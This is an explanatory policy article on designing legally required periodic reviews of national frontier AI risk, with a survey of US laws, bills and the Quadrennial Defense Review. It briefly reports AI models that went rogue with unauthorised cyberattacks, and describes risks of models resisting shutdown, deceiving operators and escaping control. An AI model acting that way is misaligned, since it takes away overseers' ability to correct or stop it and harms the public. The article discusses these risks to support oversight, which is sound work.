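# Periodic Statutory Reviews of National Frontier AI Risk: Planning Assumptions, Independent Assessment and Review Cycles

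## What is a statutory review of national frontier AI risk?

A statutory review of national frontier AI risk is a recurring examination of the harm that the most capable AI models could do to a country, which a law obliges the government to carry out and report on. Governments already review defence, civil emergencies and climate change in this way. No known law requires a review of AI with all the parts listed below, so the term describes a design and not yet an institution. The parts are:

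- A legal duty. A statute names the official or body who must examine the risk, sets the interval between one review and the next (the review cycle), and specifies who receives the report.
- A statement of planning assumptions. The authors write down what the government treats as true about the future so that it can plan, for example that it would have a year's warning before criminals could use a capability that only the leading laboratories have today.
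- An independent risk assessment. Someone who did not write the review, and whom its authors cannot overrule, gives a separate judgement of how likely and how severe the harm is.

A review's conclusions depend heavily on its planning assumptions. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) examines five US proposals for governing AI and defines assumptions as the conditions each proposal presumes to be true. Some assumptions recur across several proposals, and the paper warns that if a shared assumption is false, it could undermine entire governance frameworks. A national review would face the same danger. If a government assumes a year's warning and gets two months, its plans for stockpiling medicine, training hospital staff and repairing networks would all run ten months late because of that one assumption. An assessor who answers to the review's authors has little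 incentive to point out such a weakness, which is why the authors are not allowed to overrule the assessor.

### Frontier AI and the risks to a country

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Narayanan and colleagues use a definition that covers capabilities "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge", so the frontier moves as models improve. Legislators need something easier to check and often choose the amount of computation used in training. The House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Congress has not passed, would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and would have a new secretary adjust the figure every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A periodic review would face the same difficulty, because a fixed threshold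 will eventually cover ordinary models, and changing it makes one review harder to compare with the last.

The main risks to a country fall into four classes. In a cyber attack, someone uses a model to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks faster or more cheaply than human experts could. In chemical or biological misuse, a model gives people the knowledge or practical help they lacked to make or spread a weapon. In a loss of control, a model acts against the intentions of the people running it, and they cannot correct or stop it in time. Failures of essential systems become a national risk when hospitals, banks and power companies rely on the same few models, because one fault can then disrupt them all at once.

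These classes overlap. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described frontier models that had "gone rogue with unauthorized cyberattacks", which were also small-scale failures of control. The list could also be longer. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) also count deceptive content and biased outputs among the risks of frontier AI, and a legislature would have to decide whether those belong in a review of national risk. Ziosi and colleagues treat that choice of scope as a key step in managing any risk because it determines which harms get emphasis, whom the assessors consult and how much risk they regard as acceptable.

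### How a national review differs from an assessment of one model

Most AI risk assessment today concerns one model at a time, and the developer often does it. In OpenAI's 2023 approach to frontier risk, which Narayanan and colleagues examined, the company's developers and outside testers probed a model for dangerous behaviour, and the company published system cards to make its work more transparent. An outside auditor may also check whether a developer has met its obligations. Jonathan Tam notes in *United States* that Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028.

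A government can also test models. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone produce chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

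Such assessments inform a decision about whether to release the model, hold it back or add safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues cover the process from planning to mitigation. They write mainly about what organisations that develop, deploy or integrate AI systems can do, with regulators and auditors in supporting roles. A national review starts from the country instead. It estimates how much harm is likely over the coming years, given all the models people can obtain and the condition of whatever those models could damage. Its readers are ministers and legislators who have to decide what to spend, what to protect and whether to change the law.

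Adding up the model assessments would not give a government this national picture, because the risk to a country also depends on things that no test of a model measures. Suppose testers find that a model can break into a simulated control system of the type that water utilities use. What this means for the country depends on whether any utilities have left such systems reachable from the internet (exposure), whether they can detect an intruder and shut him out (defences), and which groups have both access to the model and a wish to use it against a water supply (actors).

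Some invented figures make this concrete. A rough formula for the expected number of successful attacks in a year is

expected successes = N × a × s

where N is the number of hostile groups, a is the number of attempts each group makes, and s is the share of attempts that succeed, which depends on the model's skill but also on exposure and defences. With 10 groups, 20 attempts each and a success rate of 1 per cent, a country should expect 2 successful attacks a year. With 50 groups, the same 20 attempts each and a success rate of 10 per cent, it should expect 100. Both countries could be holding the same test report on the same model.

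If a second model passes the same test, adding up the assessments would double the estimated risk in both countries, but that estimate could be too high or too low. The number of attacks may hardly change if the second model only gives the same groups a choice between two equally good tools. If it is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, N could rise many times over.

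Test results are still needed to estimate s, but they are one input among several, and different agencies hold the others. MeriTalk reported, for example, that Gottheimer asked for mandatory reviews of models and, as a separate priority, for more staff and money for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend water systems, hospitals and electric grids. A national review would make someone responsible for comparing the two and judging whether extra money would do more good in a testing laboratory or at a water utility.

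### Why put the review in law?

Ministers can order a review of AI risk without a statute, but they can also decline to, or wait until after a crisis. A statutory review falls due on a date set in law, whether or not the timing suits the government. Timing is easy to neglect in this field. Narayanan and colleagues did not analyse when to govern because the proposals they studied rarely discussed the order of measures. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) did suggest that AI policy may need periodic review while the technology is developing rapidly, but the suggestion was about keeping policy up to date rather than measuring the risk.

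A statute can also fix what each report must contain, so that readers can compare editions and ask why an estimate has gone up or down. If the government chooses the format each time, it can quietly drop a measure that has got worse. The nearest US example is section 823 of Title 6 of the US Code, which requires a recurring report to Congress on global catastrophic and existential risk. According to the official text on govinfo, each report must include expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately.

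A statutory duty also binds the next administration, until the legislature repeals it or lets it lapse. The Congressional Research Service described federal attention moving from AI safety under President Biden towards security concerns in President Trump's second term. Trump's executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to develop a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to new models, and a later president could withdraw that order without Congress. AP noted that the accord he and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary.

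Carson and Rogers, two former members of Congress writing in *Breaking Defense*, urged Congress to enact a catastrophic-risk assessment partly because it would help the Defense Department rank such risks against other existential threats such as nuclear weapons. This is a prediction by supporters of a bill, not evidence that a review has had this effect. A law can set a report's deadline and headings, but it has much less control over how candid the writers are, and a government that dislikes the duty can deliver a report with little substance.

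### The case against

A review takes up the time of people who are in short supply. Section 822 of the same US law requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess catastrophic risk with senior officials from across the government. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 6, Domestic Security*, these include the White House national security staff, the FBI, the Treasury, NASA and the departments of State, Energy, Health and Defense. A review of AI would probably need a similar range of departments, as well as specialists in frontier models, who would have less time to test models or repair networks while they drafted and cleared the report.

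Recurring reports can also become a formality. Officials learn what satisfies the committee that receives them, update the figures from the last edition and soften the text until no department objects. One way to check whether this happens is to examine the long record of the US Quadrennial Defense Review, which Congress required the Pentagon to produce every four years.

A false sense of being prepared would do more damage than either. Once a report exists, ministers may believe that somebody is managing the risk. In a slow-moving field that belief takes years to become outdated, but AI changes faster. Section 823 called for a first report by December 2023 and the next one ten years later. According to AP, the public knew AI in late 2024 mainly for straightforward tasks such as researching information and generating images, and two years later frontier models were solving complex, multistep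 problems independently. A government that relied on a 2023 assessment of AI until 2033 would comply with the law, but its plans would be based on outdated technology.

These objections apply more strongly to some designs than to others. A narrow scope keeps the cost down. An assessor whom the authors cannot overrule makes it harder for the review to become a ritual, because that assessor can state publicly that a new edition only repeats the last one. Written assumptions let readers notice when a review is out of date. If a review assumed a year's warning and a new capability reached criminals within two months, the plans built on it need revision, even if the next review is not yet due. This reply rests on reasoning, however, because there is no three-part review of AI whose results anyone could examine.

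### Does any enacted law combine the three parts?

As of early December 2026, the United States appears to have no such review for AI. Section 823 comes closest. It creates a legal duty to report at a fixed interval, and its subject is broad enough to include AI, since the summary on PolicyRisk mentions accidental and intentional risks from new technologies. The section also asks for the uncertainties attached to each estimate, but stating what is unknown is different from setting a planning assumption, which is something the government has decided to act on. The law calls for expert estimates, but the Secretary of Homeland Security submits the report and decides with the head of FEMA which outside parties take part, so there is no independent assessor whom they cannot overrule.

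The defence act for fiscal year 2026 contains two duties that partly amount to a statutory review. It created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee under the Secretary of Defense. The committee must assess where AI is heading and what risks it brings, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*. The act requires this report only once, and Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe the committee as a place where senior Pentagon officials form their own department's policy. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, a neighbouring provision requires the department to assess its major AI systems by 2028 and disbands the responsible team by 2030.

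Other laws regulate developers or systems. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into risk categories and sets requirements for each, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The position in Europe and Asia is less certain than in the United States, because a duty to review national risk could be in a civil-emergency or security law whose title doesn't mention AI.

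Pending American bills also concern models and the companies that build them, as described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The article identified three serious proposals on frontier AI in Congress at the start of December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated and would let the government block dangerous ones, but none has become law. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, though the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers the scope and timing of any new AI law uncertain while the other party holds the White House.

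## Which recurring reviews of AI risk exist or have been proposed?

No known law has all three parts of a statutory review for AI, but several laws and bills contain at least one. The table is current as of early December 2026. It includes some one-time reporting duties because Congress could renew them. "None" in the last two columns means the known terms of the law or bill contain no such requirement.

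| Instrument | Legal status | Who reviews | What they review | Interval | Planning assumptions | Independent assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 | US law | Secretary of Homeland Security, with FEMA | Catastrophic and existential risks, including new technologies | Ten years | None; uncertainties only | Outside experts contribute, but the Secretary submits the report |
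| AI Futures Steering Committee (defence act for fiscal 2026, section 1535) | US law until 31 December 2027 | Senior Pentagon officials | Future AI, its military use, adversaries' progress | Once, by 31 January 2027 | None | None |
| AI model assessment (same act, section 1533) | US law; team ends 31 December 2030 | Pentagon team | Major AI systems in Pentagon use | Once, by 1 January 2028 | None | None |
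| Autonomous weapons reports (defence act for fiscal 2025) | US law until 31 December 2029 | Pentagon | Approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Yearly | None | None |
| SB 53 | California law | California Department of Technology | The act's definitions of models and developers | Yearly | None | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 112 | EU law | European Commission | The act's lists and rules | Yearly for some lists, four-yearly for the whole act | None | None |
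| S. 2938 (2025) | Senate bill, referred to committee | Secretary of Energy | Test results, options for regulation, existential and economic risks | Within 360 days, then yearly; ends after seven years | None | Third parties assess models only |
| S. 5616 (2024) | Lapsed Senate bill | New office in the Commerce Department | Definition of a covered model; new risks from advanced AI | At least every two years | None | None |
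| FRONTIER Act (2026) | House bill | Commerce Department; Government Accountability Office | Thresholds and rules; the market for verifiers | Yearly or two-yearly | None | Licensed verifiers assess single developers |
| Foushee amendment (2026) | Proposed for the fiscal 2027 defence bill | Secretary of Defense | Catastrophic risks from the Pentagon's own AI | Once, within 180 days, then a yearly certificate | None | None |
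| Harrigan amendment (2026) | Proposed for the fiscal 2027 defence bill | Pentagon | Highly advanced AI and adversaries' AI | Yearly | None, but scenario exercises | None |

Most of these duties cover less than the risk to a whole country. Officials in California and the EU reconsider the categories in their own laws, and much of the periodic work under the FRONTIER Act would be similar. The Pentagon reviews cover AI used by the department and its adversaries, which leaves out most of what happens in hospitals, banks and water utilities. Only the 2022 act, one of the studies in S. 5616, and S. 2938 deal with what AI could do to the general public, and only the 2022 act is in force. None of the listed duties requires a government to write down its planning assumptions or gives legislators a second estimate of the national risk from someone the reviewing department cannot overrule.

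Review duties probably tend to cover definitions because definitions are easy to check. An official needs only an afternoon to compare a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations with the models on the market, but estimating national harm requires intelligence on hostile groups and knowledge of how well thousands of organisations defend their networks.

The concentration on the Pentagon has more to do with how Congress works. Basumallik and colleagues describe the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy, as one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year. Members therefore try to attach AI provisions to it, and these naturally tend to concern the department the bill governs. The bill can also carry wider measures. Lawmakers first proposed the Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, as an amendment to the defence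 bill, and Congress later used that bill to expand the programme. The NDAA for fiscal 2019 effectively barred the government from using certain Chinese telecommunications companies, such as Huawei and ZTE.

### The national review already in force

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 established the ten-yearly report required by section 823 of Title 6. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, prepared the first assessment, published in October 2024. It covered six hazards: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes.

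Such a broad survey helps Congress compare AI with older dangers when it allocates funding. A single interval for all six hazards is harder to defend. The chance of a supervolcano erupting hardly changes in a decade, so an estimate from the first edition will still be usable when the next is due in 2033. Basumallik and colleagues note that frontier AI developers release new models many times a year. Congress could keep the ten-year cycle for natural hazards and ask for a new AI chapter every year or two, which would take only a short amendment to an existing law.

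### What the Pentagon already has to report

The AI Futures Steering Committee, led by the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has the broadest AI-specific duty in force. Its other members include the vice chiefs of the armed services, several under secretaries and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, according to DefenseScoop's article on the compromise NDAA text that Congress later passed, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*.

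The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist today, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match or exceed people at any mental task. It must also forecast how AI might reach that point, examine how advanced AI would affect military commanders and their ability to override it, and assess adversaries' progress. It must then analyse the threats such AI would create and develop options to counter them.

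The forecast and the threat analysis are close to what a national review would contain. Any forecast of AI progress rests on assumptions, such as how soon an adversary could copy an American model, and a careful author would state them even though the law does not require it. Under the text reproduced by AGORA, the report must be unclassified and the Deputy Secretary must publish it. Only an annex may be classified, but officials could put the most informative forecasts there.

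Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the committee has the means to do this well. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and required it to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before the report is due. Its busy members may hand the work to subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress but postpones the difficult disagreements. The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. As of 30 June, no public document showed whether it had, though the law does not require an announcement.

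In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks wrote to the Secretary of Defense about the committee's importance for competition with China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). Basumallik and colleagues report that he asked for a staff briefing within 60 days, and that the committee will exist for 11 months after it reports, with no further product due. Congress could use that period to ask for a second edition of the report, which would show whether the first forecasts had held up.

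The model assessment in section 1533 has a narrower purpose. A Pentagon team must finish a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027 and apply it to the department's major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems used solely for research or testing do not count. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. For example, the definition could exclude a tool that helps 40 planners choose targets but would include an office assistant used by 5,000 clerks. A national review that ranked AI systems by their number of users would have the same problem.

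Unlike the Steering Committee, the Section 1533 team must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of reaching each major milestone, so Congress can question its progress before the final product is due.

Congress has used the same approach for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. It now receives a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal systems, through 2029. Separate provisions require the Pentagon to brief the committees within 30 days of changing its policy on such weapons, and to notify them within 30 days of waiving it. These 30-day requirements are off-cycle triggers, because Congress learns of important changes without waiting for the yearly report. Congress added these duties one at a time in three successive defence acts, so a future AI review would not need all its parts at the start.

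National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued in June 2026, also requires the Secretary of Defense to review the autonomous weapons policy every year because AI capabilities are changing quickly. The interval is sensible, but the requirement has no statutory force.

### Laws that review their own definitions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must consider every year whether the act's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer need changing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that legislating too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore requires companies to disclose evidence about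 their risks and gives public bodies ways to verify it, so that later laws can rest on better information.

The definitions determine which developers the state collects evidence from. If they leave out a new type of developer, the authorities may never learn of its incidents, and a national review that relied on the state's records would underestimate the risk. Checking the definitions every year makes such gaps less likely, but it does not measure the risk.

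Article 112 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk and prohibited uses, and to report on the whole act every four years from 2029. The Commission must take account of technical progress, but its task is to judge whether the law still works. It could correctly conclude that the law works even if the danger to Europeans had doubled because of something the act does not cover, such as the threat of an attack by a foreign group using a model it had trained itself.

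Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would have covered general-purpose models, and models designed for sensitive fields such as biology, if their training took more than 10²⁶ operations. At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would have sent Congress any recommended changes to this definition, based on what models could do in the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber fields. The Secretary could have recommended a higher or lower threshold, but only Congress could have adopted it.

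The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would initially set its threshold at the same number of operations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the threshold at least every two years, decide whether an increase was warranted, and publish the decision and its basis. The published decision would resemble a published planning assumption, because readers could see why the government believed smaller models were safe enough to leave out.

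The Under Secretary could raise the threshold without waiting for Congress, but could not lower it. This matters because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose, hypothetically, that a dangerous capability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today and that better methods halve the requirement every year. After two years, a developer could reach the same capability with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and fall outside the act. The Under Secretary would have to consider efficiency gains during the review, but could respond to this one only by asking Congress for a new law.

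### Bills that would make regular reports on the risk

The US Senate bill S. 2938 would come closer to a yearly national review than anything now in force. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025 with one cosponsor from each party. According to LegisLetter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to set up a programme for testing the most powerful models. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, or face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

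The Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it at least once a year. The plan would cover test results, possible standards or licences, ways to monitor computing hardware, and evaluations of existential and economic risk. The bill's broad definition of an AI incident includes loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure, serious damage to the labour market, and systems that deceive their operators.

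S. 5616 proposed a slower review cycle. The head of a new AI Safety Review Office would have studied "unforeseen challenges and new risks posed by advanced artificial intelligence" within three years, and at least every two years after that. The bill also required yearly reports, but these would have described the office's activities and included statistics on the models it had reviewed.

The intervals differ greatly. If each bill had become law on 1 January 2027, Congress would have received at least seven documents on AI risk by the end of 2033 under S. 2938 (the plan and six updates) and at least two under S. 5616. Under the 2022 act it will receive one. Seven editions would give readers six chances to compare a forecast with what happened, provided that each edition contained new work.

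S. 5616 directed the office to establish a "baseline risk", meaning a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without a covered model. Any national review could borrow this baseline. The effect of AI is the difference between the risk with such models and the baseline. If 3 in 100 attempts at some attack would succeed without a model and 5 in 100 succeed with one (again invented figures), AI accounts for 2 successes in every 100 attempts. A review that reported only the 5 would wrongly attribute to AI the 3 that would have succeeded anyway.

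Neither bill would make the assessment independent. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy would both run the testing programme and report to Congress on the dangers it found. The bill provides for third-party assessments as part of model testing, but not for a second opinion on the report. Under S. 5616, the head of the office could have prohibited the release of a model and would also have written the study of new risks. That official would have had a reason to play down dangers from models the office had allowed to be released.

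S. 5616 lapsed when its Congress ended in January 2025. LegisLetter shows no action on S. 2938 after the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025. The idea also appears in at least one broader bill, since a text from Senator Blackburn's office has a section with the same heading as the testing programme in S. 2938.

### Independent verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act goes furthest in requiring independent review. The Commerce Department would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to judge whether a developer keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Each of the largest developers would have to retain one and give it access to unredacted records at any time. An organisation would get a licence only if it could demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, and would lose the licence if new technology made its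 methods obsolete.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model. Congress would receive each emergency order and a report every six months on how the Secretary had used this power. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the market for verifiers and on their independence from the industry.

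Under this bill, the GAO would examine whether the verifiers were independent, but it would not assess the size of the risk. None of the nine sections in the summary provides for a review of national risk. The GAO answers to Congress, so the Commerce Department could not rewrite its conclusions, and the same arrangement would suit a national assessment.

The verifiers' findings could not simply replace a national review, because the bill defines catastrophic risk by what a model might contribute to in a single incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A hundred attacks that each caused $20 million in damage would cost the country $2 billion, but none would count as a catastrophe. Such a threshold makes sense for deciding when to stop one company's model, but a national reviewer would have to add the smaller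 losses together.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

In June 2026 Representative Foushee of North Carolina proposed an AI review as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days to review catastrophic and other significant risks from the department's own use of advanced AI. These risks range from weapons that choose targets without meaningful human control to systems that resist being shut down. The department would publish an unclassified summary within 30 days of sending its report to Congress.

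The amendment would cover systems trained with more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. It would also cover systems that scored high enough on tests of reasoning, coding and autonomous planning, however little computation they had used. This would include efficient models that a computation threshold alone would miss, but it would bring in far more systems, and the Secretary would have to set and defend the passing scores.

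Only the first document would be a full review. In later years the Secretary would certify that the amendment's bans on certain uses of AI "remain appropriately calibrated to current risk" and recommend any changes to the law. He could hardly do this honestly without reassessing the risk, but he would not have to show his reasoning. He would also be certifying the safety of systems that his own department had bought. The department would separately have to reassess, at least every two years, its decisions on which systems posed an unacceptable risk to human control, a duty that would be harder to treat as a formality.

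Representative Harrigan, also from North Carolina, proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in a different *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Pentagon staff would run wargames to explore how highly advanced AI might cause a national security crisis or upset existing military plans. They would then write response plans that covered coordination with AI developers and computing providers, and identify gaps in the department's powers and staffing. The amendment doesn't mention planning assumptions, but wargames can expose bad ones. For example, if a plan assumes a week's notice before an attack and the players get an hour, they can see which steps fail.

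The Pentagon would also assess adversaries' military AI in secret at least once a year. It would report yearly to the armed services committees on its findings and its progress against measurable targets, and explain any target it missed. To keep staff up to date, the amendment provides for exchanges of at least 90 days with leading AI laboratories and companies. This would ease the shortage of expertise, but people who expect to work beside a company's engineers may be reluctant to criticise its models.

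The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July 2026. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) gives the vote as 216 to 212, while MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives it as 219 to 206. The MeriTalk article reports that the bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, which would help a later review by supplying counts of what had gone wrong. The article mentions neither amendment, but it is too short for the omission to show whether the House adopted them.

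Eight days before the House vote, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill because of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December negotiators were reconciling the two chambers' versions and expected to release the final package within days. The AI measures Eastland describes restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, so it remained unclear whether the final bill would include any review duty until the text came out.

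Basumallik and colleagues suggest another way to force a regular review. They argue that if Congress writes detailed rules on autonomous weapons, it could add a sunset clause that ends the rules after one or two years unless Congress renews them. Members would then have to revisit the subject by a fixed date. However, a busy Congress may let useful rules expire, or renew them without reading anything new.

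The other bills had little time left because the current Congress was due to adjourn before Christmas, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in January 2027, the month the Steering Committee's report is due.

Outside the United States, Britain's National Risk Register covers hazards of every kind, and experts from many countries contribute to the International AI Safety Report, which no national statute requires. The table does not cover every country and may omit equivalent reviews in Canada, Australia, Japan and China.

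## What did the US Quadrennial Defense Review require, and what did it achieve?

The US Quadrennial Defense Review (QDR) is the closest legal model for a three-part review of AI. The Department of Defense completed five QDRs between 1997 and 2014, examining whether the country's strategy, forces and spending suited the threats it faced. The law required regular reviews, listed the planning assumptions that the Secretary of Defense had to report, and gave outsiders the right to assess the result. Readers can use the long record of audits and criticism to compare what Congress asked for with what it got.

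The practice began without a statute in 1993, when Secretary of Defense Les Aspin ordered a "Bottom-up Review" to free the Pentagon from its existing assumptions, according to the Quadrennial Defense Review Independent Panel's *The QDR in Perspective* (2010). Congress thought the exercise worthwhile and wrote it into law. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2014 Quadrennial Defense Review (QDR) and Defense Strategy* traces the first mandate to the defence act for fiscal 1997. The act for fiscal 2000 made it permanent.

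### What the Secretary had to report

Section 118 of Title 10 of the US Code set out the permanent duty to conduct the review. Its 2011 version, *Quadrennial defense review* (2011), required the Secretary of Defense to conduct a review in the year after each presidential election and to establish a defence programme for the next 20 years. The Secretary had to send the report to the armed services committees no later than the President's next budget, so members could read the two together.

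In 2006, Congress said that the review's recommendations need not comply with the President's budget figures. In December 2011, it went further and required them to be "fully independent" of the budget. The Secretary also had to state what it would cost to carry out the strategy at low-to-moderate risk, and how much of that cost existing plans did not cover. If a strategy needed $540 billion a year and the plans provided $500 billion (invented figures), the review should have reported the $40 billion shortfall to Congress. Without such a rule, officials can start from the money they expect to receive and describe a threat to match. The Congressional Research Service mentions a common tendency, perhaps subconscious, to minimise a problem until it fits the resources available.

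The law listed 17 items for the report, the last of which was anything else the Secretary thought appropriate. They included the threats that the review had examined and the scenarios that its analysts had developed to study them. Another item covered the assumptions. The Secretary had to report what the review took for granted about:

- the readiness of US forces
- the cooperation of allies
- warning times
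- involvement in smaller operations, and withdrawal from them
- how intense and long conflicts would be, and how they would end
- the work that contractors would do (from December 2011)

Any of these assumptions can change the size of the force a country needs. Suppose the Army takes 60 days to move a heavy division overseas. If planners assume 90 days' warning of an attack, the division can stay at home. If they assume 30 days, they must either station it abroad or accept that it will arrive a month late. A legislator who sees only the final number of divisions cannot tell which assumption produced it.

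### The Chairman's assessment of risk

The Secretary assessed the political, strategic and military risks of the strategy in consultation with the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. Once the review was complete, the Chairman wrote a separate assessment of it, which had to cover the risk and the capabilities needed to deal with that risk. The Secretary could add comments but had to include the Chairman's full assessment in the report to Congress.

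This arrangement gave the Chairman only part of the independence that the three-part model requires. He could state his view without interference, but the law also required the Secretary to consult him throughout the review, so he was judging work he had helped to shape. He would have found it awkward to criticize an assumption he had accepted a year earlier.

The two assessments were also hard to compare. The Pentagon had introduced a risk management framework in 2001 and planned to use it in the 2006 review. GAO's *Quadrennial Defense Review* (2007) found that nobody had told the Chairman to use the framework and that he chose not to. Several of the Pentagon's study teams were supposed to use it but relied mainly on professional judgement. Officials said they had struggled to develop department-wide measures of risk. Without a common scale, Congress cannot tell whether a Secretary who calls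 a risk "moderate" and a Chairman who calls it "significant" actually disagree about how serious it is.

### The National Defense Panel

The other check was a National Defense Panel of ten private citizens with expertise in national security, who examined each review under the 2011 law. The chair and the senior minority member of each armed services committee appointed two members apiece. The Secretary appointed the remaining two, who served as co-chairs.

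The panel was supposed to start work early. The law required it to be set up by 1 February of the review year, and the Pentagon had to brief it at least every 60 days. Members could thus question an assumption before officials had finished the analysis that depended on it. They could also request information directly from any part of the Pentagon, whose head had to cooperate. Within three months of the Secretary's report, the panel had to give Congress its own assessment of the review's assumptions, strategy, findings and risks. It also had to assess alternative sets of forces and compare the resources they would need with those needed for the Pentagon's plan.

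Congress anticipated some ways in which a Secretary might obstruct the panel. If he failed to appoint the co-chairs by 1 February, the other eight members could meet without them. But the panel still depended on the Pentagon's budget for its money. It also dissolved 45 days after submitting its final report, so no member stayed in office to check whether the next review had corrected the faults of the last.

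This design was the result of several amendments. In 2006 Congress left it to the Secretary to set up the panel. For the 2010 review, the leaders of the armed services committees shared the appointments with the Secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Quadrennial Defense Review 2010*, and that panel had 20 members. The ten-member rule dates from January 2011, so it applied only to the 2014 review. The 2006 text also required the panel to assess "stated and implied assumptions", a useful phrase that Congress later dropped. An author can list every assumption he is aware of and still omit the most dangerous one, such as that two rivals will never act together, because he doesn't realize he is making it.

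Congress asked the panel to do two different jobs. One, which the Congressional Research Service calls "grading the homework", was to follow the review as it proceeded and point out gaps. This required access to people and drafts. The other was to write a complete alternative with its own strategy, forces and costs, which required time and a large staff.

The panels usually failed to produce a complete alternative force. The first, in 1997, could not finish one and instead proposed the general idea of a "transformation" of the armed forces. The 2010 panel produced a strategic assessment and recommended a force but did not compare costs. The National Defense Panel's *Ensuring a Strong U.S. Defense for the Future* (2014) acknowledged that its members had "neither the time nor the analytic capacity" to work out the forces the country needed, but still recommended minimum sizes for the Army and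 Marine Corps and a target range for the Navy. The co-chairs counted 11 months of work up to the end of July 2014, which suggests that the panel started around September 2013, well after the date in the law.

### A legal rule for choosing an assumption

Most of section 118 required the Secretary to disclose his assumptions but let him choose them. Subsection (g), which Congress added in January 2008, was an exception because it specified which climate forecast to use. It required the first review after that date to examine whether the armed forces could respond to the consequences of climate change, such as natural disasters caused by extreme weather. The Secretary had to plan with the mid-range projections in the fourth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, or with more recent mid-range consensus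 projections if they were available at the time of the next review.

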